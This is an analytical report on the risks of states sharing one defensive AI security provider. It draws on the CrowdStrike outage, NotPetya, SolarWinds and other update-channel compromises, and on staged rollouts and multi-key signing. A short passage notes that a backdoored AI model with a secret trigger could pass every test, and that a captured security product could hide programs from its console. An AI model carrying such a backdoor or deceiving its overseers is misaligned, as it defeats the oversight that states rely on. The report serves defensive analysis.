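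The limits also depend heavily on how well the states would do alone:

| Each state's yearly risk alone | Highest acceptable *q*, counting failed states | Highest acceptable *q*, if harm grows with the square |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.1% | 0.35% |
| 10% | 8.2% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 18.4% | 4.7% |
| 40% | 38.8% | 17.1% |

A badly defended group of states should therefore accept a much riskier provider than a well-defended group should. Each state's interests can also conflict with the group's. A state that cares only about its own failures gains from joining whenever *q* is below 18.4%. If harm to the group grows with the square of the number of states that fail at once, then for any *q* between 4.7% and 18.4%, every state has a reason to join even though the group is worse off when they all do.

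Nobody knows *q* for a real provider. CrowdStrike entered the market in 2011 and had one worldwide outage in its first thirteen years, which would suggest about 8% a year, between the two limits. But one event is weak evidence, and this one was milder than the event in the example. It hit only some customers' machines, and CrowdStrike said 99% of systems were back within two weeks. An attacker who took over a provider's updates could cause far more damage.

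### Where the two views part

Both sides could accept this arithmetic and still reach different conclusions about what a dependent state should do, because they would use different numbers. They disagree on four questions.

1. **Can a provider contain a faulty update?** If a staged rollout stopped every common fault after two of the twenty states, sharing would be better in this example however often such faults occurred. If faults usually reach everybody before anyone notices, the limits above apply in full.

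2. **Can an attacker capture the update channel, and can the provider secure it?** Better release habits reduce accidents, but an attacker adapts. Schneider's workshop report warned that state attackers seldom bother with subtle methods while simple ones work, so past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. A provider that closes the easy routes into twenty states gives attackers a stronger reason to go after the provider.

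3. **Would a second provider fail independently of the first?** If two equally good providers each served ten states and failed independently, the limit on the squared scale would rise from 4.7% to about 8.3% for each provider. If the same flaw or the same attacker brought down both, the second would add cost and no safety.

4. **Can a state afford to wait before it installs an update?** Waiting lets other customers discover a fault first. But Raieste and colleagues report that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attack on it has shrunk from months to days, and sometimes to hours. If the delay pushed a state's own risk from 2% back up to 20%, it would lose everything it had gained from the provider.

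## Whether a faulty update can be stopped before it reaches every state

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 is the best-documented case of a defensive update harming computers all over the world. It resulted from a bug rather than an attack. One part of the company's software was written for a list of 21 entries and another for a list of 20. No one noticed the mismatch for almost five months, until one small file triggered the bug and crashed millions of machines.

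### How the faulty file passed every check

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor receives detection content as patterns, and each pattern has to fit a template in the sensor's code. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released version 7.11 of the sensor on 28 February 2024 with a new template for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data.

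The template had 21 fields, so a pattern could specify up to 21 values to look for. But the code that collected those values from the running computer supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why the company's tests missed this. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the 21st value. A stress test on 5 March also used a wildcard there, as did the four patterns that CrowdStrike sent to customers in March and April, all of which worked.

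On 19 July the company released two more patterns, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's pre-release checking program, the Content Validator, compared this pattern with the template's written definition, which listed 21 fields, and passed it. The validator contained the same wrong assumption as the template, so it could not catch the mistake. Staff relied on the validator, the March stress test and the earlier successes, and did not run the new pattern in a real sensor before release.

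On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read the 21st value from a list of 20. It lacked a bounds check, which confirms that a position exists before the program reads it, so it read past the end of the list. CrowdStrike had designed this part of the sensor to recover from bad content, but the error happened inside the Windows kernel and crashed the whole computer.

Several simple precautions would have prevented this, such as running one test with a real value in the last field or loading the file on a single ordinary Windows computer. Microsoft's certification of kernel software was little help because it tests each version of the sensor with the content files that exist at the time, and this file came months later.

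CrowdStrike released new versions of its sensor software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike released the sensor's built-in AI models the same way. But detection content went to every connected computer at once, even if the customer had chosen to keep an older version of the sensor.

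Staging the program code had not exposed the fault either. Version 7.11 passed every stage with the fault in it because no pattern had yet used the 21st field. A staged rollout finds a fault only if something triggers it during the test, so program code and detection content each need their own stages.

### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the machines

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Computers that were off or disconnected during that time did not receive it. The release came just after midnight in New York and in the early afternoon in Sydney, so its timing partly determined which countries' office computers received the file.

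Withdrawing the update did not fix machines that had already crashed. The sensor had saved the faulty file to disk and read it early in every restart, so these machines kept crashing, usually before they could download the corrected version. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* described the repair as starting each machine in safe mode, which leaves out most added software, and deleting the file.

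Repairing the crashed computers took a lot of work. The outage crashed 45,000 computers at Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, and staff switched to paper records, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*. If each repair took 15 minutes, fixing them all would take 11,250 hours, or more than two days for 200 technicians working non-stop. Even so, CrowdStrike had almost all of its Windows sensors back online within ten days.

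### How much damage it did

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the faulty update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices. The damage was still extensive because, as Microsoft noted, many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. For example, one crashed computer at an airline check-in desk can delay hundreds of passengers who have never used CrowdStrike's software.

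The best-known loss estimate comes from Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure. Its *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) covers the 500 largest US companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. It found that the outage disrupted 124 of the other 499, including every airline, and estimated their direct losses at $5.4 billion. Direct losses are lost revenue and extra expenses, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. Healthcare companies lost the most, about $1.94 billion, followed by banks with $1.15 billion and airlines with $0.86 billion. Airlines had the highest average loss per company, $143 million, compared with $6 million for manufacturers, according to Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024).

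These figures came out five days after the outage, from a model rather than from company accounts. They leave out everyone outside the Fortune 500, including governments and smaller companies, and any knock-on losses among the affected companies' customers. The worldwide total was therefore probably much higher, although nobody seems to have measured it. Parametrix expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion. Fortune (2024) reported two other estimates of insured losses, $300 million to $1 billion and $400 million to $1.5 billion.

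Nearly 60% of the Fortune 500 were CrowdStrike customers, and CrowdStrike sent the file to all of them, but the outage disrupted only about 25% of the Fortune 500, or roughly four in ten of those customers. Some of the others probably had most of their computers switched off, or ran their main services on Linux, which the file did not affect. Parametrix found that software companies, which mostly use Linux servers, fared relatively well. A common cause can evidently leave more than half of those exposed to it undisrupted and still stop every large airline in a country.

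Money is a poor measure of what happened in hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a study in *JAMA Network Open*, measured the disruption from outside the hospitals. The researchers were already scanning the internet addresses of US hospitals every few hours to detect ransomware attacks. They counted a hospital as disrupted if far fewer of its addresses responded than in the previous two weeks, or if the interface that lets other programs fetch patient records stopped responding.

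By this measure, 759 of 2,232 hospitals had disruptions right after the update. The team recorded 128 failures of the patient-record interfaces on 19 July, up from an average of six a day in the preceding two weeks. The researchers then tried to identify 1,098 services that had gone down. They classed 239 as patient-facing, including systems for viewing scans, monitoring unborn babies and reading health records. More than half of the 1,098 were either unrelated to care or impossible to identify. Most services recovered within six hours, but 43 were down for more than 48 hours.

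The study covers only hospitals that use Epic's records software. It cannot establish whether staff had a workaround, and it has no data on patient harm. Some of the disruption may have come from a separate failure of Microsoft's Azure cloud in the central United States on 18 July, which Parametrix noted. Even so, a jump from six failures to 128 is hard to explain without the CrowdStrike update.

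### Releasing to a small group first

If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the machines it eventually affected, about 85,000 would still have received it. A much smaller group would have been enough to reveal the fault, because it crashed almost any machine that loaded the file. Detecting a rarer fault requires a larger group. If a fault appears on a share *p* of machines, the chance that at least one machine in a group of *n* shows it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

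| Share of machines on which the fault appears | Group of 100 | Group of 1,000 | Group of 85,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | more than 99.9% | practically 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | more than 99.9% |

A provider should first send an update to a hundred of its own machines, which would catch the worst faults without affecting customers, and then to larger groups. In practice, it needs to see more than one failure before blaming the update, because computers also crash for other reasons.

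The provider also has to wait long enough between groups. Suppose it sends an update to 1% of machines, to 10% half an hour later, and to the rest half an hour after that. If staff take 78 minutes to withdraw a bad file, as CrowdStrike did, it will already have gone to every machine. With two-hour waits, it would have reached only 1%. Automatic monitoring can react faster, but a crashed computer cannot send a report, so to the provider it looks much like one that has been switched off. The provider therefore has to compare the first group with similar machines that have not yet received the update. If thousands of machines in the first group stop reporting within minutes and the others do not, the update is fairly clearly the cause.

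Long waits leave the later groups without new protection, which is a serious problem when attacks follow within hours. But staging can help even if it catches only some faults. In the earlier example of twenty states, the stricter limit on common failures was about 4.7% a year, while the rate estimated from CrowdStrike's record was roughly 8%. If staging stopped half of such faults before they spread widely, the rate would fall to about 4%, just inside the limit. All of these numbers are rough.

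### Which machines should go first

A first group of 85,000 machines could still do serious harm if they were concentrated in a few critical organizations. Mass General Brigham alone lost more than half that number. If the group had consisted of that health system and another nearly as large, both would have switched to paper. If the provider had instead picked 1% of all machines at random, Mass General Brigham would have lost about 450.

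The same choice arises between countries. Suppose twenty states each have 100,000 protected computers, and the provider wants to begin with 5% of the total. It could send the update to every protected computer in one state, or to 5,000 in each state. A bad update would crash 100,000 computers either way, but sending it to one state would cause that government to lose all its protected computers. Spreading it across all twenty would cause each government to lose one in twenty, which most offices can work around.

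Drawing the first group from all countries also tests the update better than always starting with one state. A fault might appear only with Greek language settings, for example, or with tax software that only Brazil uses. If another state always went first, the provider would not discover that fault until the update reached Greece or Brazil, possibly in a later stage with far more machines.

Starting with one country still has some advantages. Its government can put repair staff on standby, and if something goes wrong, nineteen unaffected states can help. A group drawn from every state also puts the update inside every government from the start, which is a disadvantage if an attacker has tampered with it. A random 5% might also include the one server that a whole ministry needs, so the provider should choose by type of machine as well, beginning with test systems and ordinary office computers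 that have spares.

Governments may find it hard to agree on the order in which states receive updates. A state that always goes first takes the damage from every fault, and would probably want payment or another privilege in return. Rotation is fairer, but detection content can change several times a day, so with twenty states, each would go first every few days and could hardly prepare each time.

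If states can choose when they receive an update, most will prefer to receive it late. CrowdStrike now lets customers delay content updates. Delaying is sensible for each customer, but if everyone waits for others to test an update, the first group to receive it will contain too few machines, or the wrong kinds, to reveal a fault. An agreement between states could prevent this by requiring each member to put a small share of every type of machine, perhaps 1%, into the first group.

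### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft have changed

CrowdStrike corrected the immediate error quickly. It added the missing bounds check on 25 July 2024 and two days later began checking the number of fields automatically whenever it compiles a sensor. It also created tests that put a real value in every field, began testing every new pattern, and hired two outside companies to review the sensor's code.

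Detection content now also goes out in stages, which is the more important change for dependent states. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes a new distribution system that releases content to one group after another and monitors the results. Customers can set different schedules for test systems, workstations and critical machines, or hold a machine at a particular version of the content. If a computer keeps crashing, the sensor is supposed to detect this and put it into safe mode automatically. This is the company's own account, but the measures address the causes of the outage and the slow manual repairs that followed.

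Microsoft has put pressure on the other antivirus vendors, which since 1 April 2025 have had to meet new requirements to keep the right to sign kernel drivers for Windows (*Preparing for what's next*, 2025). In August 2025, Microsoft released Quick Machine Recovery, the promised tool for repairing computers that no longer start. At first it worked only over a wired connection, and support for company Wi-Fi was due later. If the tool works on a large scale, a repeat of the 2024 outage might last hours rather than days. But the tool also gives Microsoft another way to change millions of computers at once, so it needs the same care as any other update channel.

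Moving security software out of the kernel has taken longer. In March 2026, Geller (2026) reported in the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive that customers might have to wait years for results, but Microsoft made the first version of its Windows endpoint security platform generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026 (Microsoft, *What's next*, 2026). With this platform, Windows itself collects information about files, running programs and system settings and passes it to a security product, which runs like an ordinary program and can have Windows block an action. If the product crashes, Windows should keep running.

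Eight vendors have committed to using it. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release their first products by the end of 2026. CrowdStrike and ESET plan to do so in the first quarter of 2027, when Microsoft will also offer a preview version of Defender. SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI are due to follow by mid-2027.

However, Cimpanu (2026) points out in *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* that these products will only partly leave the kernel. CrowdStrike says the platform will "augment" its kernel protection, and it argued in 2025 that security software still needs kernel access because attackers operate there too.

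Independent experts who spoke to Geller saw drawbacks in moving security products out of the kernel. Pavel Yosifovich, who teaches programmers how Windows works internally, said that a security product outside the kernel may learn of a new program only after it has started, which can be too late if the program does its damage quickly. Jeff Tang, a consultant, said that malicious software running at the same level as the security product has an equal chance of shutting it down. Microsoft's platform may partly solve the problem of late detection, because Windows can block actions on the product's behalf. Tony Anscombe of ESET expects some functions to stay in the kernel and others to move out.

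A crash like that of 2024 therefore remains possible at the end of 2026, although releasing content updates in stages and automatic recovery should make it smaller and shorter. Eight competing vendors also share Microsoft code through the new platform, so a state that buys from two of them to avoid a shared failure will still depend on the same code in both products.

### Faults that do not crash anything

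CrowdStrike's faulty file was detection content, which the company describes as separate from the AI models in its sensor. A fault in a hosted AI model would in some ways be easier to handle. The provider can send 1% of requests to a new version and the rest to the old one, and if something is wrong, it can switch everybody back within minutes without anyone having to visit a machine and delete a file.

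But somebody has to notice the fault before the update can be stopped. CrowdStrike monitors its staged releases for crashes, slow machines and sudden jumps in false alarms. A new model that blocks the payroll program in twenty ministries would soon cause such a jump. If the model instead becomes worse at recognizing attacks, it will set off none of these signals. The number of alerts may even fall, which looks like a drop in attacks.

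A small first group is also much less likely to reveal missed attacks than crashes. Suppose the old model misses 2% of attacks and the new one misses 4%, and that the first group faces 100 real attacks while the provider waits. The new model would miss about four of them, but the old model would miss four or more about 14% of the time by chance, so four misses would be weak evidence that the new model is worse. The provider also won't have these counts while it waits, because nobody has detected the missed attacks yet.

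A recent fault in a Microsoft service shows how long a silent error can last, although no AI model was involved. Cimpanu reports that an update in July 2026 introduced a flaw into Entra Connect Health, an online service for monitoring the systems that manage user accounts. An attacker used the flaw to collect administrators' email addresses and details of how customers had set up their systems. Microsoft fixed it in November, about four months after the update. By contrast, CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw its faulty update, which crashed computers on every continent. There seems to be no public case so far of a new AI model quietly weakening defences in many countries, but such a case might well have gone unnoticed.

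Wrong verdicts can also cause damage that remains after the provider restores the old model. The faulty model may have deleted files, locked accounts or opened a network connection that should have stayed closed, and each state would have to find and reverse those actions. This problem becomes more serious as AI systems take on more defensive work. CrowdStrike now advertises AI agents that investigate an attack across a customer's computers, user accounts, cloud services and networks, combine the evidence into a single verdict, and then respond in stages. Staging the response is a useful safeguard, but a wrong verdict would still affect all of those systems, which previously might have had separate tools and analysts.

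Providers can look for silent faults before release by replaying old attacks to the new model. They can also run the old and new models on the same live data for a while and have analysts examine the cases where they disagree. If they disagree on one event in a thousand, and the first group produces 100,000 events a day, analysts will have a manageable 100 cases to read each day. This comparison will not reveal attacks that both models miss.

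Friendly testers could also stage harmless attacks on the first group and count how many the new model catches. In about 1,000 staged attacks, a model that misses 4% would miss around 40 and one that misses 2% would miss around 20, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. Dependent states could run these tests themselves instead of relying on the provider's figures. But the results would cover only the kinds of attack the testers thought to try, and a model with a backdoor triggered by a secret signal could pass every test.

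## Whether an attacker could reach every state through one provider

A provider that accidentally releases a faulty update will withdraw it as soon as it understands the problem, but an attacker who controls the update channel will try to keep the provider from noticing. Attackers have taken over update channels on a large scale at least twice, in operations that the US government attributes to Russian intelligence services. In June 2017 attackers used the updates of a Ukrainian accounting program to destroy data at more than 2,000 companies. In 2020 attackers used the updates of an American network management program to spy on US government agencies.

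### A tax program on a million computers

Since 2015 Ukraine has required all but the smallest businesses to report their invoices to the tax authority electronically, according to Comarch's *E-Invoicing in Ukraine*. Many used M.E.Doc, which also let a firm's departments exchange financial documents. The program came from Intellect Service, a small Kyiv company. VOA reported that M.E.Doc had 400,000 clients, including around 80% of Ukrainian companies, and Fortune (2017) reported that it ran on about a million computers.

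*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) says that the government required businesses to use M.E.Doc. That is probably too strong, since a more recent guide, Integra International's *Ukraine E Invoicing*, lists M.E.Doc among several optional programs. The law seems to have required the reports but not a particular program. Even so, a government rule helped put one small company's code inside most firms in the country, and a treaty that supplied defensive AI to its members could do the same across many countries.

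The Slovak security company ESET examined every M.E.Doc update from 2017 and found a backdoor in three of them, released on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. The attackers had hidden it in a large, otherwise legitimate module, and ESET thought it very unlikely that they could have done this without the program's source code. M.E.Doc regularly sent requests to its maker's server to check for new versions. The backdoor added stolen passwords to these requests and received commands in the replies, so a network administrator would have seen only an accounting program contacting its maker.

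The backdoor also collected the official number that Ukraine gives every organisation doing business there, so the attackers knew whose network they had entered and could treat each victim differently.

One attempt to use the backdoor may have failed by chance. On 18 May, three days after the second backdoored release, the attackers sent out ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand money for the key. It infected few companies. ESET hypothesizes that a clean M.E.Doc update on 17 May, which the attackers had not expected, had already replaced the backdoored module on most machines.

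The June attack succeeded. Talos, Cisco's security research group, reconstructed it from Intellect Service's logs. On 27 June the attackers used credentials they had stolen from an administrator to log in to the update server. They took full control of it and changed its settings to forward customers' requests to their own machine. Talos found forwarded requests in the log from 09:11 to 12:31 UTC. During that time, M.E.Doc programs contacted the official server as usual, the attackers' machine responded, and the backdoor ran what it received. The attackers then restored the original settings, and somebody wiped their machine that evening. Talos saw no new organisations infected outside the forwarding period.

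The malicious program, which researchers named NotPetya, looked like ransomware and demanded $300 in bitcoin, but paying was useless. According to ESET, the attackers could not supply a working key, and the payment screen would not have accepted one.

### How the damage left Ukraine

NotPetya infected its first computers in each company through M.E.Doc. It then spread through the company's internal network on its own, mainly with two tools. EternalBlue, developed by the US National Security Agency and leaked by hackers that April, exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched. Mimikatz copied passwords from a computer's memory. According to a Columbia SIPA case study (2022), Mimikatz made NotPetya especially dangerous because it let the program spread to computers without the flaw. If an administrator had logged in to one unpatched computer, NotPetya could use the administrator's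 password to infect hundreds of patched ones.

ESET found that NotPetya reached other countries through private connections between foreign firms and their branches or partners in Ukraine, not by searching the internet for victims. Fortune (2017) reported that, according to the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, every known German infection had begun in a Ukrainian subsidiary. Ukraine accounted for 75% of the infections ESET detected among its customers. ESET believes the attackers underestimated how far the program would spread.

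The damage abroad was still large. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs over ten days. About as many computers failed at Mass General Brigham in the CrowdStrike outage, but repairing each one meant deleting a single file. Crosignani and colleagues list losses of about $1.8 billion at eight large companies, including $670 million at the drug maker Merck, $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at Maersk. By the paper's conservative estimate, these companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion, and customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most.

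CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* cites estimates of up to $10 billion in worldwide losses. Crosignani and colleagues' two figures add up to $9.1 billion, and they leave out Ukrainian and Russian firms, government agencies and hospitals. If customers' losses count, the true total was probably above $10 billion. One of the hospital groups, Heritage Valley in Pennsylvania, lost its heart care, radiology and surgery systems for about a week, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware*. The department charged the six Russian military intelligence officers in October 2020, though an indictment is only an accusation.

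Ukrainian police raided Intellect Service a week after the attack, and the interior minister said they had blocked a second attack from its servers. By then, program failures had made businesses miss the June tax deadline, and the government proposed moving it to July. A state that had to cut off its defensive AI provider during an attack would face a worse problem, because it would lose its protection when it most needed it.

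### How SolarWinds signed a backdoor

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor and manage their networks. Intruders entered the company's own network as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

The SolarWinds attackers spent months studying how the company built its software. Krebs on Security (2021) recounts that they inserted test code into an Orion update in October 2019. SolarWinds sent the update to customers without noticing the code, which showed that the method worked.

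In the real attack, the intruders placed a small program, which investigators later named SUNSPOT, on a machine in the build system. According to CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, the program checked every second whether the machine had begun to compile Orion. If so, it replaced one source file with a copy that contained a backdoor, waited for the build to finish, and restored the original. Before replacing the file, it confirmed that the original was the version the attackers expected, because a mismatch could have broken the build and prompted developers to investigate.

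The attackers did not alter the source repository, where SolarWinds stored its official code, so even a government that had inspected the code before buying Orion would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the finished, backdoored versions as usual and released them between March and June 2020.

FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* describes what happened next on customers' servers. The backdoor did nothing for 12 to 14 days. It then looked for security and analysis tools, stopped running if it found certain ones, and disabled others. Its messages to the attackers imitated Orion's normal traffic.

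### From 18,000 customers to about a hundred targets

SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 customers through the backdoor. The company says that up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but some never installed it and others ran it on servers without internet access, where the attackers could not contact it. Press reports often gave 18,000 as the number of victims.

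The US government's count is slightly higher. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021), Anne Neuberger, who led the response, said the attackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. SolarWinds worked from a sample of internet records, so a small difference is not surprising. By either count, the attackers went further into the networks of fewer than 1% of the customers who had downloaded the backdoor.

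The few targets they chose were valuable. Investigators found traces of the attackers at the US departments of the Treasury, Justice, Energy and Commerce. Neuberger said the attackers had probably obtained every file and email on the compromised networks. Many of the companies made technology products, which the attackers could have used to enter more networks.

FireEye, a private security company, discovered the backdoor in December 2020, and the US government issued an emergency directive on 13 December, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. The discovery came almost nine months after SolarWinds signed a backdoored file on 24 March, and nearly two years after the first break-in. SC Media reported that two customers had earlier contacted SolarWinds about problems that, in hindsight, seem to have come from the attack. The Washington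 Times (2021) described concern in the Senate that the government might never have found the intruders on its own.

FireEye published signs of the attack that everyone could look for. One alert organisation can protect all the users of a shared product, which is a reason to share one. But that organisation has to be able to see what the product is doing, and if twenty states relied on the provider's sensor as their only security software, perhaps none of them could.

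Removing the backdoor did not end the intruders' access. FireEye found that they switched to stolen passwords and ordinary remote access, then routinely deleted their own backdoors. All nine agencies had to commission independent reviews to confirm that the intruders had gone. Some reviews were still unfinished in mid-March 2021, three months after the discovery, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the Administration's Response* (2021).

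### Destroying once or spying for months

The NotPetya attackers could also have spied for longer. Their backdoor copied files and passwords as well as ran programs. When they used it for destruction, they revealed it and lost their access to most of the companies in Ukraine. Talos thought this was such a large sacrifice that the attackers probably had, or could easily get, similar access to the targets they cared about most.

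Destruction makes sense for an attacker when immediate damage is worth more than months of future intelligence, for example at the start of a war. Years without a destructive attack are therefore weak evidence of how an attacker would use a captured channel in a crisis. Neuberger similarly warned after SolarWinds that access on this scale could become disruptive, even though the attackers had so far used it for spying.

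Waiting for a crisis has risks for the attacker too. If defenders have a 10% chance each month of finding a backdoor, the backdoor has a 39% chance of surviving nine months and an 8% chance of surviving two years. A routine update can also remove it by accident, as one may have done in May 2017. An attacker who wants to strike on a particular day would need to capture the channel shortly beforehand or use it early to gain other ways in, as the SolarWinds intruders did.

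A captured channel also lets the attacker choose which states fail together, and how many. A buggy update hits whichever machines are on and vulnerable. An attacker who can recognise each customer could disable the defences of only three states out of twenty, so that the other seventeen have less reason to get involved, or disable all twenty, so that no ally can help. The models that assume a shared fault strikes states at random therefore understate the danger from an attacker who can choose the worst combination.

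Still, neither attack harmed most of the customers it could have reached. Ukrainian police confirmed just over 2,000 affected companies, about 0.5% of M.E.Doc's 400,000 clients. That count probably missed many victims, and some clients must have had their computers off or an older version installed. But the attackers seem to have wanted to do as much damage as possible, so even a determined attempt may leave many customers unharmed. The damage was still severe, because the victims included ports, drug factories and hospitals.

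### Why a backdoor can pass through a staged rollout

If a provider releases an update to three groups of customers, two hours apart, a backdoor that stays dormant for 12 days, as the one in Orion did, will reach every customer in four hours, well before it activates. The provider could wait 15 days between groups, but the last customers would then get their protection a month late, and an attacker who knew this could set the backdoor to stay dormant for two months.

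Even with an active backdoor, attackers may not break into any of the first customers to get the update. If they pick 109 targets out of 18,000 customers, a random 1% of customers will include at least one target about two-thirds of the time. But attackers who know which customers go first can ignore them until the rollout is complete. Even if they do break into one, somebody has to notice, and that took many months with SolarWinds.

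Releasing M.E.Doc updates in stages over four days would not have stopped NotPetya. The version of 22 June contained a backdoor, but it worked normally as accounting software for five days before the backdoor fetched NotPetya and ran it. Even if Intellect Service had staged that release, every customer would have had it by 27 June. Staging controls the files that a provider releases, but it doesn't stop an attacker from sending commands to a backdoor that is already installed.

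Staging updates makes a quick attack harder because the attacker must either plant a backdoor and wait, which gives defenders time to find it, or gain control of the system that determines which states receive which updates. Without staging, an attacker who captures the update channel can destroy data everywhere within hours.

### What security software would add

M.E.Doc was an accounting program and Orion was a network management tool, so neither was primarily a security product. Attackers have also compromised the updates of security products, though with less damage so far.

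On 20 January 2026, customers of eScan, an Indian antivirus product, received malware from its official update server. According to Help Net Security's *eScan AV supply chain compromise*, the malicious update stopped the antivirus from working properly and blocked further updates, so eScan could not send a repair the usual way. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the files allegedly carried a signature made with a compromised eScan certificate. CyberMaterial's *eScan Antivirus Updates Spread Malware* reports that the attack lasted about two hours and that it reached only some customers because the attackers had broken into a regional server.

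Two months later, attackers distributed malicious versions of Trivy, a tool that developers use to scan software for security flaws. An advisory from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre, says that Trivy's maker had disclosed a breach on 1 March but had not replaced all its credentials properly, and that the attackers struck again on 19 March. Their malware stole credentials from systems that other companies use to build and release software. Capturing one security tool could therefore help an attacker capture other companies' update channels.

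No attacker is known to have captured a defensive AI system that many states depend on, so what follows is inference. The biggest difference from NotPetya would be reach. M.E.Doc ran mainly on the machines of people who did the accounts, and NotPetya needed a leaked attack tool and stolen passwords to spread further. A security sensor already runs with high privileges on every laptop and server, and its provider already delivers updates to every state that relies on it. An attacker who controlled those updates would not need to spread from machine to machine or use private connections to cross borders.

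Some defences that limited NotPetya would therefore help less. The advertising company WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because its systems were not fully integrated. Separating a ministry's networks gives little protection if they all run the same sensor, updated from the same source.

An attacker would also be harder to detect. The backdoor in Orion had to hide from security software or switch it off, and either risked discovery. An attacker who controls the security software itself can make it ignore certain programs while the console still shows every machine as healthy.

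An attacker could also target the provider's records of the code it scans. These records include flaws that governments have not yet fixed, so an attacker who copied them could break into twenty states' systems by different routes without tampering with an update, and the break-ins might look unrelated.

What an intruder could do would depend on how a state receives its defensive AI. If staff only send code to a hosted model and read its answers, an intruder at the provider can steal that code and give bad advice, but cannot directly run programs on the state's machines. Human approval of updates offers less protection than it may seem to. M.E.Doc's updates installed automatically, but FireEye notes that administrators at Orion's customers downloaded and installed each update themselves. They approved the backdoor because they had no practical way to find it in a compiled program. Approval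 should work better for a patch in readable source code, if the reviewer understands it.

### What a better guarded provider might prevent

NotPetya is fairly weak evidence that attackers could compromise a large, careful provider. RFE/RL reported that, according to the head of Ukraine's cyber police, Intellect Service had ignored many warnings from antivirus companies about its security, although the company said it was innocent. The attackers needed only one administrator's stolen credentials to redirect the updates of a million computers. A leading AI company should be able to prevent that.

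SolarWinds is harder to dismiss because it supplied much of the US government, and its attackers tested their method and then waited months before using it. Its chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, warned that companies around the world might build their software in similar ways. He had an obvious interest in presenting the weakness as common, but SolarWinds later decided to build its software in three separate environments and compare the results, which suggests that its original process was too easy to subvert.

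Better monitoring might have caught the intruders. CrowdStrike's *Stellar Performances* reports that an AI detection model the company released in September 2019 recognised SUNSPOT as malicious with high confidence, although the attackers created the file about five months later. This is encouraging, but CrowdStrike was testing its own product on a single file it already knew was malicious. If attackers this careful had expected to meet a common security product on that machine, they might also have tested their program against such products and changed it until they no longer detected it.

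These cases can't be used to estimate how often an attacker would capture a well-guarded provider, because nobody has counted the failed attempts and successful spies may remain undiscovered. But the earlier example of twenty states suggests how rare such captures would need to be. On the squared scale, the limit for common failures was about 4.7% a year, and accidents alone accounted for about 4% even with a staged rollout. That leaves 0.7% for attacks, or about one every 140 years. If only the total number of failures matters, the limit was about 18%, which leaves room for about one attack every seven years. Both limits assume that an attack does no more harm than an accident. They would have to be stricter for an attack like NotPetya, which destroyed data and forced Maersk to reinstall almost 50,000 machines.

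## Whether the update channel can be made safe enough to share

NotPetya and the SolarWinds attack both worked because one company's machines determined what all its customers installed. Four safeguards can limit what an intruder at such a company can do: signatures from several key holders, public logs of every release, independent rebuilding of programs, and signed build records. These can protect ordinary programs reasonably well but AI models much less well, and none of them can force a provider to keep supplying a state.

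### Signatures from several key holders

With ordinary code signing, anybody who controls one private key can sign anything. In 2008 an intruder used the systems of Red Hat, a Linux vendor, to sign malicious copies of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) reports that Red Hat believed the key was still safe inside special hardware. Even so, the company had no secure way to make customers' machines stop trusting the malicious files.

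Their solution was The Update Framework (TUF), open-source software that divides trust among four roles, each with its own keys:

- *Root* keys sign a list of the keys that count for every role, and of how many signatures each role needs.
- *Targets* keys sign a list of the files that customers may install, with a fingerprint of each.
- *Release* keys sign a list of the current versions of the other lists, so an attacker cannot mix old and new ones.
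- A *timestamp* key signs a short-lived statement of which release list is the newest.

A sensor that uses TUF starts with the timestamp, follows it to the release list and then the targets list, and installs a file only if its fingerprint matches the one listed there. At each step it checks that enough key holders have signed, that the list has not expired, and that it is no older than the last one received.

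A thief who steals only the timestamp key can hide new updates from customers until one of the other lists expires. The Update Framework's *Security* explains that the lists expire because trust should lapse unless somebody renews it. The thief needs enough timestamp, release and targets keys together, or enough root keys, to deliver a malicious file. If somebody steals a targets key, the root holders sign a new list without it.

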